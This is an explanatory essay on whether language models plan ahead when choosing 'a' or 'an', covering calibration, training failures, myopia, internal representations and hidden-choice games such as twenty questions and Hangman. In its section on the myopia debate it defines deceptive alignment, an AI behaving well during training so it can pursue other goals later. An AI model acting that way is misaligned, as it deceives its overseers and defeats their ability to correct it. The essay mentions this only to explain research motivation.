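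The study covered 19 base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a coding problem, and continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens. Cao and colleagues used 5,000 examples of each type of text. The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the models' own writing kept rising. Larger models drifted about as much as smaller ones on articles and stories, and somewhat less on code. The error shrank so slowly with scale that, at a typical rate for stories, cutting it to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

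Cao and colleagues attribute this to rare tokens. Human text contains so many rare words and ideas that even a huge training set includes many of them only once. When a model produces one, it has to continue from a context that was rare in its training data, and its next predictions become less certain.

The drift builds up over hundreds of tokens, so it hardly matters for an article and the noun after it. It matters more for the claim that the probability of "an" sums over all complete continuations. A model can give "an" the right total probability even when the long continuations that make up that total are far more varied and incoherent than what people write.

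Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy but raises the log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues prove that one could avoid this trade-off by adjusting the probability of each candidate token according to how uncertain the text after it would be. As in the accountant example, correcting the present token requires an estimate of the future. The procedure assumes that one can train accurate predictors of this future entropy, and it isn't practical because it needs a separate predictor for each position and candidate token.

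### Probabilities that are too hard to compute

For some texts, no efficient model can give the right next-token probabilities, however long it trains. The document about prime factors in the previous section is one example. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves a stronger result using logical formulas.

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some choice of values. Checking a proposed choice is quick, but nobody knows a quick way to find a choice that works for every formula that has one, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Suppose every text in a language consists of a formula followed by values that make it true, written as 1s and 0s. A program can easily check whether a text belongs to this language.

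The first value after the formula is the hard one to predict. For any formula F, we can write the formula "if x, then F", where x is a new variable that comes first in the list. Setting x to 0 always makes this formula true, so the text can always continue with 0. It can continue with 1 only if some choice of values makes F true. A model that could just tell whether the probability of 1 is above zero could therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

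Extra training data and time don't help, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length and a network of reasonable size can't store all the answers. This relies on a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Lin and colleagues also show that for some languages, no efficient model can get within a constant factor of the right probabilities.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) partly answers the objection that a language of logic puzzles has little to do with text that anyone produces. It uses texts that a program can generate quickly. If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then there are such texts on which every efficient next-token model has an avoidable loss that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.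 For example, a program might pick a short secret key, print a long random-looking string computed from it, and then print the key. The program has the key from the start, but a model reading from left to right can do little better than guess each symbol of the string.

Models can get around these limits with extra computation. Lin and colleagues show that a model gains power if it can write intermediate text before its final output. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes a model that examines sampled continuations from a simpler model before it predicts each word. This model literally looks ahead, and it does the extra computation at every word.

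The probability of a later word is also harder to compute the further away the word is. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text of a certain length will end in the word "love", which requires summing over a number of sequences that grows exponentially with the length. The choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the next word, so the hardness results are no reason to doubt that a model can get the probability of "an" right in the accountant sentence.

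### A task that training fails to teach

Training may not find the right probabilities even when they are easy to compute. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a path-finding task on a star-shaped graph, where several arms, each a chain of numbered nodes, meet at a central node. The context lists all the connections in random order, then gives the central node and the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path from the center to that end node.

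Only the first step is hard, because the model has to choose the correct arm at the center and nothing nearby indicates which one leads to the goal. After that, each node has only one connection leading outwards, so the model can look up the next node in the list. An easy way to solve the first step is to start at the goal and follow the connections back to the center, which shows which arm is correct.

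Standard training doesn't teach the models to do this. It uses teacher forcing, which means that while a model learns to predict each node, its context contains the correct path up to that point. The model therefore soon learns to look up the next connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, only predicting the first node still trains it to work backwards from the goal, and it gets no credit for partial progress. If working backwards takes five steps, with three possible operations at each, only one of the 243 combinations reliably gives the right node.

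Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the larger pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did about as well as picking an arm at random, finding the right path about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers placed the model on a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, as expected if it had learned the cheat.

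Two changes to the training support their explanation. When the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, they learned the task, because every step was then a simple lookup. The researchers also hid the correct path during training, so the models had to predict every node from the graph alone. This was usually too hard to learn, but it worked on some of the easier graphs.

A model that gave each of five arms a probability of 0.20 would be perfectly calibrated on this task, because each arm is correct a fifth of the time. It would be forecaster A, with no idea which arm leads to the goal. (The trained models may not have been calibrated, since they had memorized their examples, and the accuracy figures don't reveal their probabilities.)

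The failure is also different from the more familiar worry that small errors add up. A model with an error rate of 1% per token has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but it could still be good at predicting each next token. In the path-finding task, the model never learns to predict the important token at all.

How far this applies to ordinary language is disputed. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it affects stories, where the writer often has to decide on a later event before writing an earlier one, but they didn't test this. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), which proposes a different type of model for planning tasks, infers that ordinary text also contains tokens that are much harder to learn than others. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that hiding the correct path did not work consistently, though it accepts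 the successes as further evidence that teacher forcing is at fault. Blondel and colleagues' defence of next-token training doesn't resolve the dispute, because it concerns only the lowest possible loss.

Like the first node in the star graph, the article makes the next word easier to predict once it is in the context. But a model can lower its loss on the article by learning only part of the pattern, which it can't do with the star graph. It can learn from many other sentences that people who handle financial records are often accountants, and even a weak link between such phrases and "an" lowers the loss a little. Training is therefore much more likely to succeed with the accountant sentence than with the graph.

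### After instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

So far we have treated the probability of "an" as a forecast of human text. This is a fair description of a base model, but companies usually train chatbots further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

Some of this training still uses log loss, on examples of good answers. The model's probabilities are then still forecasts, but of the example answers rather than of human writing in general. Reinforcement learning instead rewards complete answers and makes highly rewarded ones more probable, regardless of how often people write them. The result is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability.

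Suppose this training makes "an accountant" five times as likely relative to every other continuation in the worked example. Its weight rises from 0.50 to 2.50, while the other continuations still total 0.50, including 0.10 for those that begin with "an". The probability of "an" is now 2.60/3.00, or 0.87. This is a poor forecast of human text, because people still write "an" 60% of the time, but it matches the model's own output, because sampling at temperature 1 now produces "an" in 87% of draws.

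Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base model and a version trained further on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a third, also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. Across their other tests, models tuned to follow instructions were typically overconfident. Cao and colleagues likewise found that instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the models' writing and raised their log loss on human text. This helps explain how chatbots can write long, coherent answers even though base models drift.

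Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed tests. It solved more problems, but its loss on real solutions rose far above the base model's. They also tried a method that rewards answers that statistically resemble real ones and penalizes answers that are too similar to each other. In their tests, this method solved about as many problems or more, and it lowered the loss on real solutions. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to damage a model's forecasts, but a reward for correct answers alone doesn't penalize the model when its forecasts get worse.

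So the repaired premise can hold for a base model and fail for a chatbot built from it. If the chatbot gives "an" a probability of 0.87, that may reflect the nouns people are likely to write or a stock answer that earned high rewards in training.

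## What "lookahead" can mean

The claim that a language model looks ahead when it produces "an" can mean three different things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

- Informational lookahead: the probability of "an" varies with which words are likely to come later, however the model computes it.
- Represented lookahead: internal states stand for particular later words, such as "accountant", and influence the present output.
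- Planning: a representation of a later word causes both the later production of that word and earlier wording that suits it.

A model can have informational lookahead without representing any later word, and it can represent a later word without planning to use it.

### A table with no entry for "accountant"

A hypothetical table has one row for every possible context. Each row holds only the share of writers who put "an" next, such as 0.60 for the sentence about financial records and 0.02 for the one about baking bread. The table's compiler recorded which article each writer used, but not which noun.

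A program that looks up the right row of the table and prints the number is correct for every context, so it satisfies even the strictest version of premise 4. Its output varies with the words that are likely to come later, because those words determined which article the writers chose. But nothing in the program represents "accountant". The writers looked ahead to a noun they had in mind, and the table only records the result.

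There are far too many possible contexts for anyone to build this table, but a network could learn a simpler approximation. Suppose "a" is normally six times as likely as "an", and the network multiplies the odds of "an" by 12 whenever the context mentions financial records. "An" is then twice as likely as "a", as in the worked example, even though the network hasn't represented a noun. This shortcut would fail after "Someone who forges financial records is", where most people would probably write "a criminal". The full table would give the right probabilities there because it has a separate row for that sentence. Both have informational lookahead, but the shortcut is less accurate.

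### A represented word without a plan

A network uses represented lookahead if, for example, it represents "accountant" when it reaches the word "is", and this representation raises the probability of "an".

The network may not use its representation of "accountant" after predicting "an". The next forward pass might work out the noun again using only the words in the context. If so, erasing the earlier representation once "an" was printed wouldn't change how often the sentence continued with "accountant". In that case the network represented "accountant" only to predict "an", and it wasn't planning.

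Printing "an" raises the probability of "accountant" as the next word from 0.50 to 0.83. A representation that affects only the article therefore still makes the noun more likely, and on a loose reading of the definition this might count as planning. We can test whether the representation also affects the noun directly by holding the article fixed. An influence that works only through the article leaves the odds of "accountant" against "auditor" at 25 to 4, so if erasing the representation changes those odds, it also affects the noun directly.

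Hanna and Ameisen describe the reverse case with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from producing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is", which the model can predict without any information about the capital. The representation leads to the later word without affecting the words before it, so this isn't planning either. It isn't even represented lookahead in the sense used here, which requires an effect on the present output.

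Finding a later word inside a network is therefore not enough to show planning. Researchers often look for such a word with a probe, a small model that they train to read a property from the network's internal states. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model only ever prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, although printing that sequence takes no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses.

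*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's computation before an output reveals about later tokens. When the models produced strings from an artificial grammar, the computation revealed information mainly about the next few tokens. On path-finding tasks, it also revealed information about tokens much further ahead. These measurements show how much information about later tokens a model's internal states contain, but only an experiment that changes those states can show whether the model uses that information to choose between "a" and "an".

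### Gwern's zoo prompts and two meanings of myopia

In late 2022, commenters on a LessWrong post by Murphy and Kinniment (2022), *Steering Behaviour: Testing for (Non-)Myopia in Language Models*, used the choice between "a" and "an" to argue about whether GPT-3 was myopic. Murphy and Kinniment were interested in myopia because they considered its absence a likely precondition for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. By their definition, a myopic model generates each token using only what it has learned for minimizing the loss on that token. A non-myopic model can accept a higher loss on the next token to get a lower loss over several tokens.

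The writer Gwern replied that GPT-3 must be non-myopic. He argued that the correct article depends on the word after it, so a model with no information about that word could do no better than the base rate. GPT-3 seemed to do better, so he concluded that it must be inferring the later word.

Gwern tried two prompts about a zoo. The first described "a fierce predator from India, colored orange" and ended with "The animal in the cage is". GPT-3 gave "a" the higher probability, which fits "tiger". When he forced it to use "an", it continued with "Indian tiger". The second prompt described "a clever great ape from Indonesia, colored orange". GPT-3 was split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", and it continued with "orangutan" either way. Gwern had expected roughly 95 to 5 if the model followed the base rate, and 5 to 95 if it had predicted "orangutan". He attributed the near-even split to the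 many writers, including some at respected organizations, who use "a orangutan".

The rise from about 5% to 45% is good evidence of informational lookahead. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 represented "orangutan", because the table of context frequencies also does much better than the base rate, and it doesn't represent any noun.

Gwern raised a similar worry himself. He had changed a lot of the wording between the two prompts, so phrases such as "clever great ape" might favor one article directly, through simple statistics of English, without any recognizable inference to "orangutan". Both prompts contain "colored orange", so that phrase alone can't explain the difference. He would have preferred a prompt in which one artificial token at the beginning determines whether the final word starts with a vowel, but OpenAI's servers were overloaded that evening, so he settled for the examples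 he had.

Kinniment replied that Gwern was using a different definition and that his examples were not evidence of non-myopia as the post defined it. A myopic model can be very good at inferring later words, as long as all this processing serves to reduce the loss on the next token. In another reply, the authors accepted that the prompts were evidence that GPT-3 infers later tokens. But they wrote that inferring "orangutan" helps to predict "an", and that nothing suggested the model was sacrificing accuracy on "an" to do better on "orangutan".

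Gwern used "myopia" to mean that a model represents the next token and nothing beyond it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, another forum post, calls a model cognitively myopic if it doesn't consider the future at all, and concludes that training on next-token prediction is not myopic in this sense. GPT-3 could therefore be non-myopic by Gwern's definition but myopic by Murphy and Kinniment's. A model that is myopic in their sense can still plan, because a representation of "accountant" could cause both "an" and "accountant" without making the model's probability for either word less accurate.

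Murphy and Kinniment's post gives an example of such a sacrifice. Suppose the training text contains "this" 10,000 times, followed 9,999 times by an ordinary English sentence and once by the symbols "~!@" and then a long row of the letter a. A non-myopic model might produce "~!@" after "this" far too often, because the row of a's would then be very easy to predict.

One commenter objected that the distinction disappears if a model minimizes a proper loss, because the best prediction of the next token and the best prediction of the next several tokens come from the same distribution. In the accountant example, raising the forecast for "an" from the correct 0.60 to 0.90 increases the average penalty on the article from 0.67 to 0.98. The penalty on the noun doesn't fall, because teacher forcing supplies the article from the text, whatever the model predicted. The objection is strong for base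 models, since any base model that reaches the lowest possible loss is myopic by this definition.

The objection doesn't apply when a model learns from rewards for whole answers that it wrote itself, and Murphy and Kinniment expected to find non-myopia in such models. They gave OpenAI's InstructGPT models more than 1,000 prompts that asked for a random choice between two answers labelled with neutral tokens such as "A" and "B". If one answer was offensive or false, three of the four models gave its label noticeably less probability. Murphy and Kinniment first interpreted this as foresight, but later realized that a model could be reacting to the offensive words next to the label in the prompt, the same problem as with "clever great ape". OpenAI also clarified that it had trained most of these models to imitate highly rated answers, so the experiment hardly tested reinforcement learning.

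### Anticipation in GPT-3 and GPT-4

The LessWrong post on anticipation in GPT-3 and GPT-4 is more sceptical than Gwern. It defines anticipation as reasoning about possible continuations while predicting the next token. To anticipate in this sense, a model has to reason about only some aspect of the later text, and it need not tend to produce the text it anticipates. Anticipation is therefore close to represented lookahead and weaker than planning.

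The post discusses a poem by GPT-3 about an angry turtle, in which one line ends in "true" and the next in "friends with you". This looks like foresight, because most other rhymes for "true", such as "stew" and "queue", would be odd after "with".

The post offers another explanation. In poems, the line after one that ends in "true" often ends in "you", so it tends to contain words that are common before "you". A model can learn to produce such words after "true" without predicting the line's last word. Each of them makes similar words more likely, until "you" is clearly the most likely next word. A model trained on poems with the second word of every rhyme removed might still learn to write lines that suit "you". Like the table that records only articles, it would have learned how the later word affects the words before it without learning the later word itself.

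The post's author also gave GPT-4 tasks that seemed to require anticipation. In one, f squares a number, g adds 2 and h multiplies by 3, and the model had to combine them to turn 4 into 50. The answer is g(h(f(4))), so the model has to write the last operation first. GPT-4 answered f(g(h(x))), although it could work out that this equals 196 when x is 4. It also failed to unscramble "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw", because it tended to use "saw" as the verb. When the author told it to try several combinations of functions before answering, it could find the right one.

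These failures are good evidence that GPT-4 didn't work out a complete solution before its first token. They are little evidence about whether it represented a likely noun before an article, which is much easier. The post's author concluded that models could produce surprisingly sophisticated text without anticipation, but accepted that they might anticipate in some tasks and not in others. The poem can't show which explanation is right, since both predict the same words.

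Later researchers could test the alternative by changing a model's internal states. In a 2025 study described by Hanna and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of the planned rhyme in a couplet. The rhyme changed, and so did the words leading up to it. A line can therefore suit its final word because the model has represented that word in advance. But Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead in couplets, even though the larger ones rhymed more than half the time, so the older post's explanation may still be right for many lines of verse.

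### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Even if a network represents "accountant" before the article, training may not have prepared that representation for later use. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a network's internal states contain information that helps with later tokens.

When a transformer processes a token, it can use the internal states it computed at earlier tokens. Errors on later tokens therefore also affect how training adjusts the earlier computation, so a network might learn to compute something that doesn't help with the next token but helps with later ones. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. Alternatively, the features most useful for the next token may also be the most useful later. Wu and colleagues call these features breadcrumbs. The network computes them for its current prediction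 and reuses them in later passes.

To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues trained models so that errors on later tokens could not influence earlier computation. They call these models myopic, a third meaning of the word. Let L(θ, φ) be the total loss when weights θ compute all the earlier states and weights φ make the present prediction. A model with weights θ is myopic if no φ makes L(θ, φ) lower than L(θ, θ), which means that its weights are the best ones for the present prediction, given the earlier states. If the best ordinary model has a much lower loss than the best myopic one, pre-caching is important for the task.

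They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each step the model receives a random number x and usually just has to repeat it. Occasionally it has to add up sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers instead, which is much easier if it has already computed each sine. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to compute the sines in advance, even when only 1% of steps required the sum, so that about 90% of the sines were never needed. In that version their loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

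On English text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with ordinary training had a loss of 3.28 nats per token, and a myopic one had 3.40. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had 5.33. Most of the benefit from earlier tokens therefore didn't depend on pre-caching. Wu and colleagues also trained a network to make only the present prediction, using earlier states from the ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens reduced the ordinary model's present accuracy very little. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, but the largest they tested had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

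The accountant sentence fits the breadcrumbs explanation well. Representing "accountant" at "is" immediately helps to predict "an", so even a myopic model could learn to do it. The representation may also help the next forward pass produce the noun, but the model didn't need a training signal from the noun to learn it. If the sentence instead ended in "is known as the", representing "accountant" at "as" would not help predict "the", so breadcrumbs couldn't explain it. The same is true of Austin in the sentence about Texas.

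A representation with no immediate use can also arise without pre-caching. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature at positions where that feature helps predict the next token, it may also compute the feature at positions where it doesn't help. A network that learned to represent "accountant" before "a" or "an" might therefore do the same before "the".

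Rofin and colleagues tested this on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represents the state of the board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. They repeated the training run and estimated how much each part of the training signal contributed to these features. For the squares that don't affect the next move, the 95% interval on their measure of influence was 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing and 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching. The interval for direct help with the next move included zero. In this network, most of the seemingly forward-looking features probably came from shared weights rather than from preparation for later moves. An Othello model is very different from a model of English, but a representation of "accountant" before "the" could have the same origin.

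### From the value of a sum to its computation

The probability of "an" equals a sum over later words. The argument from marginalization supports a conclusion about internal representations only if one also assumes that a model must compute this sum to output the probability.

The probability of "an" can also be calculated without summing over later words. In the worked example, 0.60 is also 1 − 0.30 − 0.10, the probability left after subtracting those of "a" and of no article. The sum over later words is no better evidence that the model adds up their probabilities than this second equation is that it subtracts the alternatives. The lookup table satisfies both equations without adding or subtracting anything.

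The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level how the hardware carries them out. The sum over later words is a description at the computational level. Represented lookahead and planning are claims about the algorithm, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

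Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute. People often combine uncertain evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and some researchers have inferred that the brain represents probability distributions. Others use Bayesian models only to describe what an ideal observer would do and make no claim about mechanisms. Critics such as Bowers and Davis have called the whole approach misguided.

Colombo and Seriès argue in *Bayes in the Brain* (2012) that we can hope to learn that the brain is a Bayesian machine to the extent that Bayesian models predict both people's performance and features of the underlying neural mechanisms. By this standard, accurate probabilities for "an" are not enough to show that a model sums over later words. We also need evidence from inside the network. If the model adds up the probabilities of continuations, it should have an internal quantity for "an accountant",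 which the lookup table lacks. Removing that quantity should lower the probability of "an" from 0.60 to about 0.20, since the other continuations with "an" make up 0.10 of the remaining 0.50.

Accurate outputs are still some evidence about how a network produces them. No network can store a separate number for every context, so one that gives good probabilities for "an" in a wide range of new sentences must use a more efficient method. Representing the likely nouns is a plausible one, because the network has to predict the noun after the article anyway and the same knowledge about accountants applies in many sentences. But learned associations between phrases and articles are also efficient, and they may be accurate enough in familiar sentences like the one about financial records.

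## Committing to one word versus weighing many

If a network represents likely nouns when it reaches "Someone who handles financial records is", it may represent one of them or several. If it is committed to "accountant", the other nouns no longer affect the output. It holds a distribution if several nouns affect the output, each in proportion to its probability.

A network could also represent only its best candidate, with limited confidence, and otherwise rely on how common the two articles are. In the worked example, "an accountant" has a probability of 0.50, and continuations without an article have 0.10. If the network splits the remaining 0.40 at the usual ratio of six "a" to one "an", then "an" gets 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56. A network that weighs every continuation gives "an" 0.60. These two outputs are hard to tell apart, but only the second depends on the probability of "auditor".

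Commitment changes the output much more. If the network has committed to "accountant" as the word right after the article, the probability of "an" is close to 1. If it has committed only to the noun, "a certified accountant" is still possible, so the probability of "an" is 0.86, as calculated earlier.

### Noun first or article first

Many people would say they think of the noun first and then choose the article to match, whereas a language model has to produce the article first. Both orders produce each phrase with the same probability if they use the same joint distribution over articles and nouns.

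Let x be the article and n the noun at the end of the phrase. A noun-first procedure draws n from P(n | c), the total probability of all phrases with that noun, and then draws x from P(x | n, c). An article-first procedure draws x from P(x | c), the sum over all nouns, and then draws n from P(n | x, c). By the definition of conditional probability,

P(n | c) × P(x | n, c) = P(x, n | c) = P(x | c) × P(n | x, c).

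Every pair of article and noun therefore has the same probability under both procedures. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) stress in *Thinking into the Future* that working from left to right is only one way to break a joint distribution into steps.

The worked example looks like this when arranged by noun and article. The missing 0.10 belongs to continuations with no indefinite article.

| Noun | an | a | Total |
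|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| bookkeeper | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| auditor | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The noun-first procedure draws "accountant" with probability 0.58 and then "an" with probability 0.50/0.58, or 0.86. The product is 0.50. The article-first procedure draws "an" with probability 0.60 and then "accountant" with probability 0.50/0.60, or 0.83, which also gives 0.50. The other cells work the same way. Under either procedure, about half of a million finished sentences would have "an" before "accountant", so we can't tell from the frequencies alone which one produced the text.

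This holds only at temperature 1. If both steps use a temperature of 0.5, "an" comes up 78% of the time when the article is sampled first and 82% when the noun is, because the lower temperature sharpens the distribution over articles in the first case and over nouns in the second.

### Why 0.60 counts against commitment

The noun-first procedure needs a random draw before the article. With human writers, the randomness is easy to explain because different writers think of different nouns. If 60 of 100 writers put "an" after "is", each of the 60 may have been certain of the next word, and the figure of 0.60 describes only the group.

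A language model contains no such group. Because the forward pass is deterministic, a network that committed to a later word in this context would commit to the same one every time. The probability of "an" would then be close to 1 if that word were "accountant" and close to 0 if it were "bookkeeper". A probability of 0.60 fits neither case, so it counts against commitment. The equivalence proof doesn't affect this argument, because it allows a random draw at either step and the network makes none before the article.

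Log loss also discourages commitment where people's choices vary. Suppose "an" follows 60% of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 0.60 has an average penalty of 0.67 nats at the article. A model that gives it 0.99 averages 1.85 nats, because its penalty is 4.6 nats in each of the 40% of cases without "an". A network that has committed to the noun but allows for "certified" gives "an" a probability of 0.86, and even its average penalty is 0.88 nats. Reinforcement learning doesn't impose these penalties, so a chatbot can come much closer to committing to one word.

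A probability of 0.60 for "an" doesn't show that the network weighs many nouns, since a single best candidate or a learned link between financial records and "an" could also produce it.

There is some direct evidence that networks can keep several options open. *Internal Planning in Language Models* used path-finding problems with two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. When a model was solving a problem correctly, its internal states carried more information about the correct path it didn't take than about the decoy. The difference shrank on longer paths but didn't disappear. The problems were small and artificial, and the measurements don't show that the information about the other path affected the output.

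### Three exceptions

In some contexts, a network that weighs many possible later words and one that commits to a single word give almost the same output. After "A sea creature with eight arms and no bones is", perhaps 97% of writers would put "an", nearly all of them with "octopus" in mind. Giving "an" a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.97 raises the average log loss only from 0.13 to 0.15 nats. A probability near 1 is therefore no evidence of commitment here, because a network that gave every sea creature its proper weight would also produce it.

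A second exception arises if the network's choice depends on irrelevant wording. It might settle on "accountant" after "Someone who handles financial records is" and on "bookkeeper" after "A person who handles financial records is". The network would then commit to one word in each forward pass, but the average probability of "an" over many wordings could still be 0.60. A researcher who reported only that average would wrongly conclude that the network weighs both words in each pass.

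Models can learn to use irrelevant text in roughly this way. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks loosely based on wordplay. In one task, the model has to name two linked items and then the thing that links them, much as someone writing the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." needs the punchline before writing the question. In one version of the training, each example began with a random string. When given new random strings, these models produced varied and original answers even with greedy decoding, and in some conditions they did better than with temperature sampling.

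Nagarajan and colleagues conjecture that when variety comes only from the final draw, a network has to process many possible ideas at once and add up what they imply for the next token. A random string may let it select one idea and compute the next token from that. If they are right, the string supplies the early random draw that the noun-first procedure needs before it picks the article.

Committing to one word would predict ordinary English poorly. Suppose people write "an" 60% of the time after every wording of a sentence, but a model gives "an" a probability of 0.99 after 60% of the wordings and 0.01 after the rest. Its average log loss is 2.2 nats, which is worse than if it always gave 0.99. It is also badly calibrated, because "an" follows in only 60% of the cases where it gives 0.99. A well-calibrated model therefore can't behave this way across many contexts, but one probability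 for one sentence isn't enough to rule it out.

The third exception is text in which the noun has already appeared. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning contains "the word is accountant", the probability of "an" can be close to 1 when the model reaches the article. In another run, the model may sample "bookkeeper" in its reasoning and then give "an" a probability close to 0. The model is then following the noun-first procedure, with the randomness coming from an earlier token draw. Across many such runs, "an" may still appear in 60% of the answers, even though its probability in each run is close to 0 or 1. The argument from determinism therefore has to use the probability of "an" given everything the model has written, including any hidden reasoning.

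### Twenty questions and other unstated choices

The same argument applies when a chatbot claims to have made a choice without stating it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, imagine a person playing twenty questions with a chatbot. The person tells the chatbot to "think of an object without saying what it is", asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the person regenerates that last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits.

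Regenerating a response samples again from the same context. If the network had settled on an object at the start, that object would have a probability near 1 every time. Shanahan and colleagues describe the objects that still fit the conversation as being "in superposition", with each answer ruling some of them out. They take no position on whether the network explicitly represents any of these objects. In a footnote on the exception for reasoning text, they note that a hidden monologue recording the object would solve the problem.

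A good forecaster of human text should name different objects. Someone reading the transcript of a game between two people can't know the secret object before the player reveals it, because players with different objects can give the same answers. The right probabilities at that point are therefore spread over several objects. A base model that put 0.99 on one of them would be poorly calibrated, although a chatbot meant to play the game properly should do that.

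Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, have since tested whether 17 real models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, commit to a choice without stating it. They asked each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and the conversation continued with a reply that it had done so. They then asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on, with 200 separate trials for each number. An honest player with one number in mind says yes to exactly one of the ten questions, so the probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1, even if the player's choice varies from trial to trial.

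For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was 0.05 or less. These models nearly always answered no, perhaps because a guess at a number from 1 to 10 is usually wrong. A few others came close to 1, including Llama-3.1-8B at 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.09. But a sum of 1 doesn't prove that a model has a number in mind, since a model that said yes at random to a tenth of guesses would also reach it. GPT-4o's result looks like a coincidence, because its sum was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20. With ten numbers, it said yes to 7 in about 60% of trials and to 6 in 20%. If its forward pass had settled on 7 before the question, it should have said yes to 7 almost every time and to 6 almost never.

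Huang and colleagues also asked two models to choose an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o did so after about 75, and in 13.5% of games it answered all 250 without a contradiction. The researchers argue that a player with a fixed object only has to compare it with the one in the question, so contradictions shouldn't become more likely as the game goes on.

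This is weaker evidence than the number game. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. A model that makes so many mistakes when told the object would also contradict itself if it had privately chosen one.

In a third task, the models had to imagine four numbers, rearrange them according to a series of instructions, and report the last one left, which should have matched a number set aside earlier. Most models that answered directly succeeded in fewer than 6% of trials, and the best succeeded in 26%. DeepSeek-R1, which could write down the numbers in its reasoning, succeeded in all 150 trials. Because the task requires a model to rearrange the numbers correctly as well as keep them fixed, failure alone doesn't show that the model hadn't committed to its numbers.

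Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested consistency by splitting a conversation into several copies. A model hosted a game of Hangman, in which the other player guesses the letters of a secret word. After four turns, the researchers asked for the word in one copy of the conversation. In the other copies, they asked whether the secret word was a particular candidate, testing the revealed word and four others that fit the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. They also ran a version in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness.

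The four models passed in 2% to 12% of Hangman games and 2% to 26% of patient interviews when the researchers deleted their reasoning after each turn, as chat services often do. When the models kept their private reasoning, they passed in 82% to 98% of Hangman games, but in 16% to 82% of patient interviews. In Hangman, the three larger models did about as well with a short private note that they updated each turn. This is good evidence that the models could play the game and mainly lacked a place to record the word.

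Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model given only the public conversation can't do this. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "jazz" and "fuzzy", and the player guesses the letter j. The host must say yes if the word is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzzy". The model's probabilities depend only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so they can't be right for both.

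The proof assumes that either word could be the secret after the same conversation. A model that always chose "jazz" after a particular opening could answer every question consistently without writing the word down, because each forward pass could recompute the choice. This predictable choice would still be a commitment. The proof therefore rules out only a secret that varies between games with identical transcripts. The experiments show that these models don't use a predictable secret either.

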